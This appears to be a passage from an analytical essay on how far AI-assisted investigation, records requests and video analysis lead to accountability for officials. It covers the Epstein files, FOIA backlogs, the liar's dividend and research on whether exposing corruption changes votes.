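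Hungarian activists had a similar tool, Red Flags, from 2015. It checked tenders for 40 warning signs and could identify suspicious ones before anyone signed a contract. Journalists often reported what it found, but Orbán's government stayed in office for another eleven years.

### Leaks and who acted on them

The Epstein files are the best recent test of AI on a large release of documents. They included 3 million pages, 1.1 million emails, and 200,000 images and videos. The New York Times built an AI agent that answered reporters' questions about the files with citations, often within minutes. Even so, its senior investigations editor, Kirsten Danis, told the Reuters Institute that a team of editors and reporters was doing most of the work. People outside newsrooms could do some of it too. After a congressional committee released an earlier set of files, one hobbyist used AI to make more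 than 8,100 of them searchable, according to 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files*.

Some consequences followed quickly. In February 2026, British police arrested Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, on suspicion of misconduct in public office. In Brazil, a small group of analysts passed its findings to federal prosecutors. The group says this sped up the opening of an official inquiry and the inquiry's transfer to a national unit for transnational crime (*How a Small OSINT Team Turned the Epstein Files Dump*). Both the arrest and the inquiry are well short of a conviction, and both came from officials an American president can't fire.

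AI had no part in the most important step, getting the Epstein files. Congress ordered their release. The Justice Department missed the deadline by weeks and still withheld millions of files, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In DOJ's Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal* (2026).

### Reconstructing state violence from video

Video can bring consequences even faster if enough people film the same event. When immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, several bystanders were recording. Their videos undermined the government's claim that he had set out to attack officers. Within days, the administration moved Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol commander who had defended the shooting, out of the city. Bellingcat and several newsrooms put the recordings in order, but the main evidence was visible to anyone who watched them. Moving a commander is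 a much smaller penalty than charging an officer.

Criminal penalties take far longer. Open-source investigators traced the missile launcher that shot down flight MH17 in 2014, but a Dutch court did not convict three men of murder until November 2022, more than eight years after the attack. The men were tried in their absence and have not served their sentences because they stayed where Dutch authorities could not arrest them. Faster image analysis would have helped early in the investigation, but it would not have helped get the men extradited.

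### Records requests on both sides

AI can help citizens who don't know the law write a precise request for government records, but it can also help anyone who wants to swamp an office write thousands. US federal agencies received 1.5 million requests in 2024, nearly double the number five years earlier, while the number of officers handling them hardly changed. Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) partly blames automated bulk requests. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, filed thousands in 2024, sometimes several a minute, a pace that requires only a simple script.

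The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) includes a survey of 193 federal records professionals. Forty-six percent said they had received AI-generated requests, and half didn't know whether they had. Most of those who reported receiving them estimated that they made up a tenth or less of all their requests. These figures are rough because respondents mostly guessed from odd wording, legal citations that were almost correct, and speed, such as 100 requests arriving within seconds.

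In the United States, staff cuts probably did more damage to public access to records in 2025 than AI did. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that 25 departments and agencies lost 16 percent of their full-time records staff in a year, while their backlog grew by 27 percent to about 325,000 requests. The Education Department lost more than half of its staff, and its backlog grew by 84 percent. The Small Business Administration increased its staff by half and cut its backlog by nearly three-quarters. But the Treasury's backlog stayed level even though it lost 39 percent of its staff. Jones et al. (2026) reviewed 339 lawsuits and found that lawyers for at least 13 agencies had told courts that the cuts made the agencies miss deadlines.

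Britain's experience also suggests that AI doesn't flood every public office with information requests. Central government received 20,592 requests in the first quarter of 2026, 10 percent fewer than a year before, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). Yet British authorities complain of the burden, and Scotland's information commissioner told mySociety that the number of requests was unprecedented. The strain may fall mainly on councils and other local bodies, or come from the requests' complexity.

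Many of the American records officers want to ban AI-generated requests or make requesters prove that they are human. A ban would hurt people who need help with writing, and officers can't reliably tell who used AI. Bundling near-identical requests from one sender seems more sensible. So does talking to requesters to narrow their requests, which the officers said worked well. Agencies can also use AI themselves, and almost 20 percent already use some form of machine learning to process requests. US law requires them to publish any record requested more than three times, but an expert quoted in Columbia Journalism Review says this rarely happens.

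Getting the records doesn't guarantee that the right person faces consequences for what they contain. One release that contradicted some of Trump's claims led to a series of firings at the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the president, while Trump remained in office.

### Closed records, missing inspectors and lawsuits

A government can best avoid scrutiny by stopping it at the first step. In fiscal 2024, before the recent cuts, US agencies fully granted only 12.1 percent of the records requests they processed (MuckRock (2026)). Officials can also fail to keep records. EFF's *Recognizing the Worst in Government Transparency* criticises the Department of Homeland Security for relying on officials to take screenshots of their own text messages.

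According to Just Security, requesters' main remedy is to sue, which often works but takes months or years and costs more than most people can afford. Some states have independent commissions that hear disputes over records, so requesters don't need to go to court.

When Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, outsiders with AI could take over some of their analysis but not their power to demand documents and question staff. Leaks can provide some of the missing information, though monitoring of officials makes leaking riskier.

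Newsrooms also face lawsuits over what they publish. Trump sued ABC and CBS over their coverage, and their owners settled for about $15 million and $16 million. CBS's owner, Paramount, needed federal approval for a merger at the time, so a cheaper defence would hardly have changed its decision. Many American states let judges dismiss weak suits against speech early, and the European Union adopted a directive in 2024 that does the same for cross-border cases. These laws protect a small newsroom that wants to fight a suit, but they don't help reporters whose owner would rather settle.

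### Calling true evidence fake

In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing objects from a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already indicated it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

Researchers call the benefit of such denials the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested it in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation won back some support from people who had only read about it, but not from those who had seen it on video. However, the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing fake video, so video evidence may now be less effective against false denials.

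Fakes can also mislead investigators. Influence campaigns already forge leaked documents, and a government could slip a forgery into a genuine leak, wait for a newspaper to publish it, and then use the mistake to dismiss the rest of the leak. If an investigation has 500 findings, one such mistake might be enough to discredit the other 499, which is a good reason to do all 5,000 hours of checking.

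Some cameras and phones now attach a digital signature to a photograph when they take it, so anyone can check whether the file has been altered. This works well when the signature survives, but many platforms strip it out and most witnesses' phones never added one, so a missing signature proves nothing. Where several recordings exist, publishing the original files lets hostile experts check whether the recordings are consistent. These methods can persuade a judge who has to give reasons, but loyal supporters can ignore them.

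### Whether exposure changes votes or prosecutions

Most people say they would punish a corrupt politician, but few seem to do it at the polls. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) combined the results of many experiments. Corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points in surveys, but about zero in field experiments, where researchers told voters about corruption before real elections. The survey figure is probably too high, because respondents give up nothing by condemning an imaginary candidate, and the field figure may be too low, because some voters never read the information they were given.

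In field experiments that Dunning et al. coordinated in several countries, voters learned a little from the information they received, but it had no detectable effect on how they voted. In a 2009 experiment in Mexico, telling voters about corruption lowered turnout by 1.3 percentage points and the governing party's vote by only 0.43 points, according to EGAP's *Brief 17*. This fits the worry that exposing corruption can make people give up on politics. Voters who already assume that all mayors steal also learn little from proof that their own mayor did.

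Exposure has worked better when an official body did it and the local media spread the news. Brazil chose municipalities for federal audits by lottery, so the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan could compare mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 election with those whose audits came out after it. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), they found that a report of two corrupt acts lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and by about 11 where there was a local radio station. AI could help write such reports in plain language, but voters seem to need to hear about them from someone they already listen to.

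*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit also made later legal action against a municipality's officials about 20 percent more likely and reduced later corruption by about 8 percent. It attributed most of the reduction to fear of penalties other than losing an election. That suggests AI-assisted scrutiny would restrain officials most where its findings reach an auditor or prosecutor willing to use them.

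Those auditors worked for the federal government, so the mayors couldn't dismiss them. A national leader who appoints the auditors and prosecutors has much less to fear from them, so the remaining check is the voters. Anger about corruption was only one reason for the Republicans' defeat in the 2026 midterms, and nobody has separated the effect of any particular investigation, let alone the effect of the AI that reporters used in it.
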